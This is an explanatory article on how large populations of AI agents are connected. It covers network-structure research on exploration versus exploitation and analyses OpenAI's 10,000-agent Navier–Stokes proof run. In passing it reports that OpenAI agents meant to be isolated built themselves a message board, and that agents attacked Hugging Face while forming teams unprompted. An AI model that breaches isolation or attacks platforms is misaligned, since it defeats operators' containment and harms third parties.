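# Designed and emergent coordination in very large populations of AI agents

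## How a population of AI agents can be connected

AI agents are programs in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, for example by searching the web or writing and running code. Developers now run many agents at once on a single problem. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents worked together on an open question about the equations of fluid flow, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

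The performance of such a population depends on the model behind the agents and on which agents can pass information to which others. Engineers sometimes fix this pattern of connections before the run starts. Sometimes the agents develop it themselves, occasionally across barriers that the engineers set up to keep them apart. Accounts of these runs easily confuse what the structure was, what it caused, and how much of the result the model's strength would explain on its own, so it helps to have terms that describe only the structure.

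### What limits a single agent

An agent is one running copy of an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps and has its own context, meaning the text that the model can take into account at a given moment. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) has a shorter definition, a model "using tools in a loop". The model writes some reasoning and a command, the software around it carries out the command, and the result goes back to the model, which then writes the next command. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, express this as a history h that grows by one action a and one observation o at each step:

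h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

Here ⊕ means "append". When the history exceeds a maximum length, the software cuts it. An agent's transcript is the complete record of its reasoning, actions and tool outputs. On a long task, the transcript can become much longer than the part still in the agent's context.

Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Anthropic's research system of June 2025, the limit was 200,000 tokens, and the leading agent saved its plan to a separate memory at the start so that the plan would not be lost if the context was cut off. The limit has since risen, and Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gives it as one million tokens for both models. Models tend to get worse at using their context as it grows, which researchers call "context rot". The Decoder reported that Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent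 on a test of finding hidden information in a million tokens of text, while the smaller and older Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 percent. Opus 4.6 can also summarise older material before its context fills up, at the risk of dropping a detail that matters later.

Time also limits an agent working alone, because it takes its steps one after another. In Anthropic's example, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched slowly, company by company, and failed, while a team that split up the list succeeded. Running three to five agents in parallel, each using several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex queries.

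By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about fifteen times as many as a chat. A team also loses information because its members have to compress what they know into messages, whereas a single agent has its whole working history in one place. Kim and colleagues call this the "coordination tax". Researchers describe how much extra agents add with a parallelisation exponent, λ, where the useful output of N agents grows as N to the power λ. Ten thousand agents produce ten thousand times as much as one agent if λ = 1, but only a hundred times as much if λ = 0.5. The idea comes from economists, who applied it to human teams and call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains.

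### The basic structures

A population is all the agents running at the same time in one effort, test or platform. A channel is any route by which one agent's output reaches another, whether or not anyone intended it for messages. A chat tool is a channel, and so is a file that one agent saves and another opens. The communication topology is the pattern of which agents can pass information to which others. Researchers draw it as a graph, with agents as points and channels as links that may run one way or both ways. In *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), information can move from one agent to another only along a link, so an agent with no direct link to the source learns a fact only if others relay it.

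Fifteen agents are enough to show the main types.

With **no links**, all fifteen agents answer the same question separately, and a program takes the most common answer. The program sends nothing back, so the agents never influence each other. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses this arrangement as the baseline for the others.

**Chain.** Each agent hands its work to the next. For example, one agent writes a specification, the next writes the code, and a third writes the tests. *ST-EVO* (2026) classifies MetaGPT and ChatDev, two early systems for writing software with agents in fixed roles, as chains. A chain of fifteen agents needs fourteen links. *Counterfactual Graph* uses "chain" for a different structure, in which each agent sees the answers of *all* the agents before it. This takes a one-way link for every pair, or 105 links for fifteen agents.

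**Star.** One agent in the middle exchanges messages with the fourteen others, which have no links among themselves. The middle agent is usually a coordinator, meaning that it assigns work to the others, whether people appointed it or it took on the role. Anthropic's research system is a star in which a lead agent splits up the query, sends out subagents and combines their results.

In a **tree**, for example, eight agents answer a question, four agents each combine two of those answers, two each combine two of those results, and one gives the final answer. These fifteen agents again have fourteen links.

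In a **fully connected** population, every agent can reach every other directly. In a typical exercise, fifteen agents each answer alone, then read the other fourteen answers and revise their own. This requires 105 links, one for each pair of agents.

**Separate groups.** Fifteen agents are split into three groups of five, and each group tries a different approach. Agents in a group can communicate with each other but not freely with the rest of the population. If every agent is linked to all the others in its group, each group has ten links, for a total of thirty.

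**Shared store.** A shared store is a database, file system, code repository or package server (a store of ready-made software components) that several agents can read or write. The fifteen agents work in one code repository, where one saves a correction and another finds it an hour later, though the two have never messaged each other. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) uses a classification from earlier work that lists a "shared message pool" as one of four typical structures, alongside layered, centralised and decentralised ones.

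Real systems often mix these types. A common hybrid keeps the coordinator of a star and adds a few direct links between workers.

### The same structures with 10,000 agents

Connecting every pair of n agents takes n(n−1)/2 links, while a star, in which one central agent is linked to each of the others, takes only n−1. For 15 agents, that is 105 links versus 14, a difference that hardly matters. For 10,000 agents, it is 49,995,000 versus 9,999. Dividing those 10,000 agents into 100 separate groups of 100, with every pair connected within each group, takes 100 × 4,950 = 495,000 links.

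The table shows the consequences, assuming that every agent sends one message along each of its links in each round. The tree has one agent at the top, 100 in the middle and 9,899 at the bottom.

| Structure | Links | Most steps for news to reach another agent | Most messages one agent reads per round | What one failure can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | never arrives | 0 | that agent's work |
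| Chain, each to the next | 9,999 | 9,999 | 1 | everything further down the line |
| Star | 9,999 | 2 | 9,999 (the coordinator) | everything, if the coordinator fails |
| Tree | 9,999 | 4 | about 100 | a branch, or everything at the top |
| Full connection | 49,995,000 | 1 | 9,999 (every agent) | that agent's work |
| 100 groups of 100 | 495,000 | 1 inside a group, never between groups | 99 | that agent's work |
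| Shared store | 10,000, each to the store | 2 (write, then read) | as many entries as it looks up | everything, if the store fails |

Context limits how much an agent can read at once. If each message is 500 tokens long, the coordinator of the star would have to read about five million tokens per round, five times what a one-million-token context can hold. Under full connection, all 10,000 agents would face that load, and the population would read some 50 billion tokens per round. An agent in a group of a hundred would read just under 50,000. The agent at the top of the tree would read about the same, but only because the hundred agents below it had condensed the reports from the bottom, and it would not see anything they left out.

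An agent with 9,999 contacts may write to only three of them, so the graph of messages sent is usually much sparser than the graph of permitted ones. The amount of extra work a team does also depends on more than its number of links. Kim and colleagues found that small teams did 263 percent more work than a single agent when fully connected, 285 percent more in a star, and 515 percent more in a hybrid. The star has fewer links than the fully connected team but required slightly more work, probably because the number of rounds matters more than the number of links when a team is small.

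Delay depends on waiting as well as on distance. In *COOP$^2$* (2026), agents without links don't wait, each agent in a chain waits for the previous speaker, and followers around a leader wait for its message while the leader waits for their replies. The two steps in this last arrangement, a star, can therefore take as long as the slowest worker. Anthropic's lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish before continuing, so one slow search could block the entire system.

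The central agent is also the weak point. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised central controller may bring down the whole network, and that the controller's possible choices multiply as the population grows. However, a coordinator that receives all results can check them before passing them on. A fully connected population has no such weak point, but it also has no central check on results, and a mistake can reach every agent in one step.

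A shared store provides a short path between any two agents with only 10,000 links. An agent that writes to it can reach every agent that reads from it, but an entry informs only the agents that go and look for it. If every agent consults the same part of the store, a false entry there can mislead the whole population.

### Three boundaries

Isolation is the absence of channels across a stated boundary. The boundary needs stating because there are three places to draw it.

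A barrier can separate individual agents from one another. If an evaluator runs a thousand copies of an agent on the same task to learn what a single agent can do, the results count as a thousand separate attempts only if the copies cannot share answers. A barrier can also separate groups whose members talk freely among themselves, so that one group's early idea does not spread to all of them. Or it can separate the whole population from the outside world, to keep the agents from affecting real systems or fetching material they should not have.

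A population can have any combination of the three. Ten thousand agents may be in constant contact inside a network that has no connection to the internet. Agents with no direct links may all have internet access, in which case any public page they can write to becomes a channel between them. A gap in the outer boundary can therefore connect agents that the inner boundaries were meant to separate, and so can a shared store that engineers installed for another purpose. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation showed the practical danger in July 2026, when they built themselves a message board.

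Isolation is also a matter of degree. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is about markets in which agents trade, but its notion of permeability applies more widely. Permeability is the extent to which events inside a system can influence the outside, and events outside can influence the inside. The paper argues that a perfectly sealed market would be useless. A perfectly sealed test would be useless too, because answers must at least reach the scorer, the automatic program that decides whether an agent has passed its task. An operator can also allow influence in only one direction, for instance by letting agents read a stored copy of the web but not post to it.

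Controlled exchange is the usual compromise between isolating groups of agents and giving them an open channel. The operator passes selected intermediate results from one otherwise isolated group to another, and decides when and in what form to share them. With an open channel, the agents make those decisions.

### From designed to emergent coordination

Agents can exchange messages without working together. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (directing who does what). Coordination is designed when people decide how agents divide the work and communicate, either before or during a run. It is emergent when agents develop a division of labour, norms or channels that nobody gave them. Most systems fall between the two.

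A chain with fixed roles is close to the designed end of the range. Anthropic's research system is a little closer to the emergent end. Its engineers made the star structure fixed and wrote rules of thumb for its size into the instructions: one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. They added such rules after early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries. The lead agent still decides how to divide each query, and small changes to it altered the subagents' behaviour in ways the engineers could not predict.

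In Li and colleagues' system, people design a rule for linking agents rather than the links themselves. Each agent declares what it can handle, and software sends each new message to the agents whose declarations match it. A "Python Expert" agent receives messages about writing or debugging code, whoever sent them. The graph changes from step to step, and agents can join or leave without anyone redrawing it.

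Close to the emergent end, people supply a goal and perhaps an empty database, and the agents must decide what to record there, how to divide the work and who has authority. Understanding AI describes OpenAI moving in this direction, from the strict hierarchies the company presented in 2025 to agents that create their own structures for the task. The agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 formed teams and divided up the work without being told to.

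Agents that cooperate without being told to during a run may have learned to do so in training. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other and encourages them to reach objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents confused them. A division of labour may therefore be emergent, in the sense that no one planned it for the task, and still owe a good deal to cooperative habits that developers deliberately trained. Brown called this training very difficult but gave few details, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the teamwork among OpenAI's agents originates during a run and how much comes from training.

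## When separated groups search better than one connected group

Agents that share every result can all use a good idea as soon as one of them finds it. They can also all drop a good idea because one early test went badly, or all settle on a decent approach before anyone has tried a better one. Economists and philosophers of science have long studied this problem in human groups as a trade-off between exploration (trying untested options) and exploitation (using the best option found so far). Their work gives operators reasons to keep groups of agents apart for a while, but it also describes conditions in which separation only slows everyone down.

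### Zollman's model of scientists

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, uses a small example to show how sharing results can do harm. Four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They estimate the probability that the new treatment is better as 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one.

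Suppose the new treatment is better, but by chance both tests go slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds. Once all four researchers have heard both results, the probabilities they assign to the new treatment being better fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again. Work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so the mistake is permanent. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and would have run another test.

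The general model comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. They proved that, under mild assumptions, an infinitely long line of agents settles on the better option when each agent sees only the neighbours on either side. Adding a "royal family" whose results everyone can see can make the whole line settle on the worse option. Zollman ran simulations to find out whether this also happens with only a handful of agents.

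In his simulations, option A succeeds half the time, and the agents know this. Option B succeeds with probability 0.501, but the agents know only that its rate is either 0.501 or 0.499. Each agent starts with a random belief about B. In every round, it tries the option it prefers 1,000 times and then updates its belief using its own results and those of its neighbours. A run ends when every agent uses A, or when every agent is more than 99.99 percent sure that B is better.

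Zollman compared three networks: a cycle, in which each agent sees two neighbours; a wheel, which is a cycle with one agent linked to all the others; and a complete graph, in which every agent sees every other. Over 10,000 runs at each network size, the cycle found the better option most often and the complete graph least often, but the complete graph was the fastest and the cycle the slowest. When he tested every possible network of six agents, the success rates all lay between about 80 and 90 percent, while the average time to success varied several-fold.

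The best predictor of a network's reliability was the share of possible links it had. Inequality in the number of links made no difference, so the wheel seems to do worse than the cycle because it has more links, not because one agent sits in the middle. Zollman also compared the complete graph with the most reliable network of six. In the complete graph, four times as many agents changed their choice after disappointing results for B, and a lone agent still trying B was almost three times as likely to give up in the next round.

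The cycle is sparse but still connects all the agents. Each agent shares its results only with its two neighbours, but those results may lead a neighbour to try B, and that neighbour's results then reach the next agent. Zollman therefore recommends limiting information without splitting the network into isolated groups.

### Where the advantage disappears

A success rate of 0.501 is very hard to tell from 0.5. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with rates of up to 0.7 for the better option, groups of 4 to 100 agents, and 1 to 6,000 trials per round, running each setting at least 10,000 times. The paper calls the difference between the cycle's success rate and the complete graph's the "Zollman effect".

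With 10 agents and 1,000 trials per round, the effect was below two percentage points when B succeeded with probability 0.51, and it was zero from 0.525 upwards. The effect grew with fewer trials per round, because small samples are misleading more often, and shrank with larger groups. With 100 agents and Zollman's original rate of 0.501, the complete graph found the better option in 99.12 percent of runs, and the cycle found it in all of them. This gain of less than one percentage point took the cycle almost a hundred times as long, with an average of 1,977 rounds compared with 20 for the complete graph.

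The complete graph never beat the cycle in these simulations, but it sometimes did in a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman. Agents in that model usually choose the option that has performed best so far but sometimes try the other. Rosenstock and colleagues ran this model with eight agents. The cycle did better when agents tried the other option 5 percent of the time, and the complete graph did better at 35 percent. Both differences shrank as the options became easier to tell apart. Agents that explore on their own can therefore share what they learn at little risk. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that making agents more exploratory or more stubborn, or setting stricter standards of evidence, is a better remedy than withholding good data.

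Even a population of 10,000 agents may still need separation. That many results should cancel out any run of bad luck if they are independent, but copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same point. When they do, 10,000 results may provide no more evidence than a few dozen. Research problems also rarely come down to a choice between two options.

### Landscapes with many peaks

Zollman's later survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), distinguishes choosing between a few options from searching through hundreds or thousands of possible solutions. Researchers picture such a search as a landscape in which every point is a solution and its height is its quality. Any sensible method of climbing reaches the top of a smooth landscape. But if the landscape is rugged, a searcher that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes the solution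 worse even though a higher peak exists elsewhere.

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 agents searching a rugged landscape. Each solution was a string of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there were about a million possible solutions. The value of each choice depended on five of the others, so a change that helped in one place could hurt in another. The agents started from random strings. In each round, an agent looked at its neighbours' solutions and copied the best one if it was better than its own. If none was better, the agent changed one of its own choices and kept the change if its score rose.

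In a complete graph, all hundred agents hold the best starting string after one round, and then they all search around it. On a line, a good string spreads by only one agent in each direction per round, so agents farther away keep searching around other strings in the meantime. Lazer and Friedman found that well-connected groups improved faster than poorly connected ones but levelled off at a lower score. If the search had to stop at an intermediate time, moderately connected groups did best.

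Agents in this simulation always judge solutions correctly. The connected group does worse because all its members refine similar solutions and miss better ones elsewhere. In Zollman's model, connected groups go wrong only because of misleading evidence. A program that checks proofs or code perfectly would therefore remove Zollman's reason for separating groups, but not the reason found in this simulation.

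The result depends on how agents copy. The philosopher Wu adapted Lazer and Friedman's model and found that groups stay more diverse if agents copy a solution that is merely better than their own instead of the best one they can see, as long as they do not copy too often.

Letting agents build on each other's work makes a larger difference. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) let agents either copy a better solution or combine their different skills to find one that neither would have reached alone. It compared a fully connected network, which has the shortest average path between agents, with a line, which has the longest. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of agents working separately. Networks that spread solutions slowly gave better results when agents mostly copied, while highly connected networks did better when agents mostly collaborated. An agent working on a proof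 would copy by replacing its own draft with the highest-rated one, and would collaborate by taking a single lemma from that draft and continuing with its own.

### Experiments with people

In experiments with people, participants decide for themselves when to copy others. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), participants guessed numbers and saw how well their own and their neighbours' guesses scored. Networks of close-knit cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less.

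A larger experiment suggested the opposite. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16. Players had 15 rounds to find oil on a map of a desert. In every network, each player could see the choices and earnings of three others, so the networks differed only in how quickly information could cross them. Mason and Watts designed the maps to favour slow networks, but groups in fast networks still did better.

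Mason and Watts attribute their result to how people decide when to explore. Simulated agents follow a fixed copying rule, whereas the players' decisions depended on the network, on strategic considerations and on how much better the best location was than the others. Zollman's survey lists this experiment among several in which limiting information can sometimes help, although Mason and Watts concluded the opposite.

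*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions among data scientists in which slow networks again did better. The participants worked on complex statistical models and adopted a new solution only if it was better than the one they had. This is close to the rule in Lazer and Friedman's simulation and may explain why the result differs from Mason and Watts's. If so, the experiments' results differ less because of the networks than because of how people used the information they received. Neither result carries over directly to language-model agents, because how they use information depends on their training and instructions.

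In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) varied the structure of 16-person networks. Dense clusters encouraged people to gather more varied information but discouraged them from producing varied theories. Dividing a population into small, tight groups may therefore preserve differences between groups but reduce those within each group.

The experiment closest to separated groups of agents is reported in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016). In it, 144 students in groups of six tried to find a cure for a virus by mixing six ingredients (*Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, Pacific Standard). There were two separate paths of discovery, and the most powerful mixtures required the final products of both (*Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*). In fully connected groups, all six members saw each other's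 mixtures after every round. The other groups worked as three pairs. According to *Collective minds*, these pairs exchanged members twice.

*The pitfalls of knowing more* (ASU News, 2016) reports that 58 percent of members of partially connected groups found the most complex mixtures, while no member of a fully connected group did. The members were 144 students in 24 groups. If half of the groups were partially connected, 58 percent would match seven groups out of twelve, so the figure may be a percentage of groups rather than of members.

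The task's design may explain why the gap was so large. In a fully connected group, everyone follows the path that led to the first good mixture. Separate pairs cannot see each other's work, so they may follow different paths. A member who changes pairs then brings the products of one path to a partner who knows the other. Without those exchanges, a single pair would have had to complete both paths. However, the experimenters designed the task to require combining discoveries, and separation would not help in the same way on a problem with only one path.

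### Island search in evolutionary algorithms

Computer scientists use the same combination of separation and exchange in evolutionary algorithms. These programs improve a set of candidate solutions by repeatedly selecting good ones and making altered copies. An island version works as follows.

1. The program divides the candidates into separate pools, called islands.
2. On each island, it selects strong candidates, alters or combines them, scores the results and keeps the better ones. Candidates compete only with others on the same island.
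3. At intervals, it copies a few strong candidates from one island to another. This is called migration.
4. Some versions also reset weak islands. The program deletes everything on them and starts them again with copies of strong candidates from elsewhere.

Migration at every step makes the islands behave like one large pool, where the first good candidate can take over. Without any migration, the islands are independent runs, so useful parts found on different islands cannot be combined. A reset frees computing time from a poor line of search, but it also removes whatever was different about that line.

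*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that combined island search with a language model. The system prompted the model with programs from one island and asked for an improved version. It ran the new program to score it and, if it worked, stored it on the same island. Every four hours, the system emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Programs could move between islands only through these resets.

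FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, beating the previous record of 496. This result is evidence for the whole system, including the language model and the automatic scoring, so it does not show how much the islands contributed. The islands were also separate groups of programs rather than agents. The same model wrote the programs for every island, and only the examples in its instructions differed.

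AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, works on longer pieces of code and uses several Gemini models. Its database of programs draws on island search and a method called MAP-Elites (Novikov and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). MAP-Elites sorts candidates into categories by their features and keeps the best one in each category. An unusual program can therefore stay in the database without beating the best program overall, which preserves variety even within a single pool.

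### Five groups instead of one

Suppose that 10,000 agents work on a problem with many possible approaches, each of which has a probability of 0.2 of succeeding. If the whole population commits to one approach, it succeeds with probability 0.2. If the operator divides it into five groups of 2,000 that choose different approaches independently, at least one group succeeds unless all five fail:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

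This calculation assumes that 2,000 agents are as likely to succeed with an approach as 10,000. If the smaller number halves the chance from 0.2 to 0.1, the probability that at least one of the five groups succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41, about twice that of a single group committed to one approach. Splitting is worse than a single commitment if each group's chance is below about 0.044. If an approach needs more work than 2,000 agents can do in the time available, all five groups fail, even if one of them chose correctly.

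A united population could also try the approaches one after another. Suppose a group of 2,000 agents needs ten days to test an approach. If the parallelisation exponent λ is 1, 10,000 agents need only two days per approach, so they can test five in ten days and reach the same 0.67 probability of success. If λ is 0.5, five times as many agents work only √5 ≈ 2.2 times as fast. Each test then takes about four and a half days, so only two fit into the ten days, and the probability of success is 1 − 0.8^2 = 0.36. Separate groups are therefore most useful when extra agents add little to a single line of work, or when a united population would not give up its first approach in time.

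The choices also have to be independent, and copies of one model tend to choose alike even when they cannot communicate. Suppose each group picks the model's default approach with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks one that no other group picks. Groups that pick the same approach succeed or fail together. On average, the five groups then cover only two different approaches, and their chance of success falls from 0.67 to about 0.35. All five pick the default about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and dividing them then gains nothing.

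Isolation prevents agents from influencing each other, but it does not give them different first ideas. An operator who wants five approaches may have to assign them, or use different models or instructions. Once the agents can communicate, conformity can reduce the variety further.

### When and how much to exchange

The theory gives no general figure for how often groups should exchange results. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), a simulation study, found that an intermediate degree of separation produced the greatest accumulation of knowledge. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that with too many links, people all learn the same solutions, and with too few, they cannot combine different ones.

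The best number of links also depends on the goal. In the simulations in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, the average payoff in a group was highest at an intermediate number of links. The number of different innovations fell with every increase in links, while the level of development kept rising. An operator who wants a wide range of ideas would therefore choose fewer links than one who wants to develop an existing idea as far as possible.

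Whether separation helps depends first on how difficult the problem is. If agents can quickly tell good approaches from bad ones, in theory they should share everything at once, because separation would only delay the spread of the answer. Separation is more useful when early results are unreliable or there are many local peaks, provided the slower search has enough time to catch up. With a short deadline, the connected group did better in Lazer and Friedman's results even on a difficult problem.

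For hard problems that reward combining ideas, both the models and Derex and Boyd's experiment support having groups work separately and then exchange what they have found. If the groups exchange ideas before developing their own approaches, they will adopt whichever idea had the luckiest start. Waiting until the very end leaves them no time to combine their findings. After an exchange, the groups need to separate again, or they will gradually merge into a single group.

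What groups share matters as much as when they share it. A proven lemma or a tested piece of code can help a group without requiring it to change its approach. A ranking of groups by progress encourages every group to copy the leader. Reports of failure save other groups from repeating the work, but in Zollman's example two honest reports of bad results ended research on the better treatment. A group that reports a failure should therefore also describe how thoroughly it tested the approach.

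These predictions rest on simulations and on experiments with groups of 6 or 16 people. OpenAI's run was far larger, with 10,000 agents, and its groups also exchanged results. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (2021) compared many network structures in simulations and found that the best one under some conditions could be the worst under others. It also found that chance was as likely as network structure to affect the outcome, so a single run can be misleading even in a simulation. To measure what separation contributes, an operator would have to run the same model on the same problem many times, with and without the barriers.

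## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run with ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether it can develop a singularity, or "blowup", in which the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a one-million-dollar prize. The official formulation has four versions, and proving any of them settles the prize question. Versions A and B state that the fluid always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it, while C and D state that it can break down under a smooth outside force. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof of C and D. In its solution, a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion, and the fluid forms a vortex that spirals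 inward and stretches out like spaghetti. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite while its speed grows without limit.

### From all the open problems to one

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On Tuesday 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other well-known questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the web. OpenAI divided them into groups of various sizes, whose members could communicate with each other.

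OpenAI gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, it suggested versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so that some agents looked for a proof of smoothness while others looked for a blowup. This kept the agents, which were all copies of one model, from all pursuing the same answer.

OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. One was the blowup question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found that such a fluid can blow up with no outside force, a result that surprised OpenAI.

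The company then decided that Navier–Stokes was its most promising target. It moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts. It switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used its coding agent, Codex, to consolidate the most useful insights from each group into follow-up prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once.

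The agents produced the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the internal one, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI counts the 88 hours from the first launch on any problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives the impression that 10,000 agents spent all of that time on Navier–Stokes. The Euler result took about 50 hours, so the agents that moved to Navier–Stokes afterwards had at most about 38 hours left. Other groups had worked on Navier–Stokes from early on, and OpenAI has not said whether the successful group was one of them.

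### What people designed

A single group had ten thousand agents, so the whole population was larger. People divided the agents into groups and decided what to share between them, which makes this a case of controlled exchange. It resembles the migration step in island search, except that Codex combined insights from all the groups, whereas an island algorithm would copy individual solutions.

| Part of the run | What OpenAI decided | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
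|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Separate groups of various sizes, with communication inside each | How many groups there were, and whether the 10,000 agents were together from the start |
| Problem versions | A and B for some groups, C and D for others | How many agents worked on each version |
| Reallocation | Agents moved to Navier–Stokes with the Euler solution in their prompts | How many moved, and whether they joined existing groups |
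| Exchange | Codex consolidated the groups' insights into new prompts | How often, which groups received them, and how much people edited them |
| Work inside a group | Agents could send messages, run code and read stored web pages | Who assigned tasks, who could message whom, and who checked the results |

The exchange may have helped even groups working towards opposite answers, because the step at which an attempt to prove smoothness fails can suggest where to look for a singularity. OpenAI has not said whether Codex passed on such insights.

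The largest gap is in the last row of the table. OpenAI says the system consists of "coordinating agents", but has not said whether its engineers gave the 10,000 agents a hierarchy or left them to form one. The run is therefore good evidence that designed groups and exchanges can be part of a successful effort, but there is almost none in it about how a single group of 10,000 should organise itself.

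### What the message counts reveal

While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. For 10,000 agents, this gives:

- 2.7 million ÷ 10,000 = 270 messages per agent
- 130 billion ÷ 10,000 = 13 million tokens per agent
- 130 billion ÷ 2.7 million ≈ 48,000 tokens per message

Over 88 hours, 270 messages would be about one every 20 minutes. Agents produced 48,000 output tokens, roughly the length of a short book, for every message they sent. Output tokens normally include an agent's reasoning and code as well as its messages, so the agents seem to have spent most of their effort working rather than talking.

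These averages are rough. "On the order of 10,000" could mean 5,000 or 20,000 agents, which would change the messages per agent to 540 or 135, although the tokens per message would stay the same. The number refers to agents running at the same time in one group, while the totals seem to cover all the work on Navier–Stokes, including that of other groups. If agents stopped and new ones replaced them, many more than 10,000 took part. OpenAI has not explained whether a message to a hundred agents counts once or a hundred times. The averages also don't show how messages were distributed among agents, and a few coordinators may have sent thousands while many workers sent hardly any.

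Even so, the totals make some structures unlikely. If each of the 10,000 agents had messaged every other agent just once, they would have sent almost 100 million messages, 37 times as many as they sent in the entire effort. Sending every message through one coordinator is hardly more plausible, because that coordinator would have had to read eight or nine messages per second for 88 hours. The agents probably used smaller teams, several layers of coordinators, shared files, or posts that many agents could read at once, but we can't tell which from the counts.

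The agents sent 4.9 million messages and produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. Subtracting the Navier–Stokes figures leaves 2.2 million messages and 170 billion tokens for the other problems, or about 77,000 tokens per message. Per token, the agents on Navier–Stokes sent about 1.6 times as many messages as the others. A larger group may need more messages to coordinate, or the agents may have had more progress to report.

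The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, which roughly agrees with the estimate of several million dollars that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort at OpenAI, gave to Quanta Magazine. But nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run.

### How much the ten thousand agents contributed

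OpenAI reported no comparison runs, such as giving the same problem to a single agent, to 1,000 agents, or to 10,000 agents without the consolidated prompts. During the run, the agents also received the Euler solution, more agents joined, the model improved, and Codex passed insights between groups. Any of these changes, or some combination of them, could explain the result.

OpenAI's Noam Brown gave most of the credit to the model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, according to Understanding AI. He said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. He added that a thousand might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive.

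Brown knows the system from the inside and was playing down his own field of research, which makes his remark more credible. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in the strength of its models, and his 10 percent is a judgement rather than a measurement. The figure is also hard to interpret, because if a strong model and a large number of agents were both necessary to finish within a week, there is no natural way to divide the credit between them.

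Understanding AI suggests that Brown may have meant that a single copy of the model would have found the proof eventually. How long "eventually" is depends on the parallelisation exponent λ. Assume that all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, which overstates their effort. The time T that N agents would need is then

T(N) = 88 hours × (10,000 / N)^λ

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents | about 12 days | about 37 days |
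| 1 agent | about a year | about 100 years |

If extra agents added little, using 10,000 made the run faster, and a patient operator could have used far fewer. If the agents divided the work almost perfectly, a single agent could not have finished in any useful time, so the result depended on having many agents. Even the one-year estimate assumes that a single agent could keep track of its work for that long. OpenAI has not published the data needed to calculate λ for this run.

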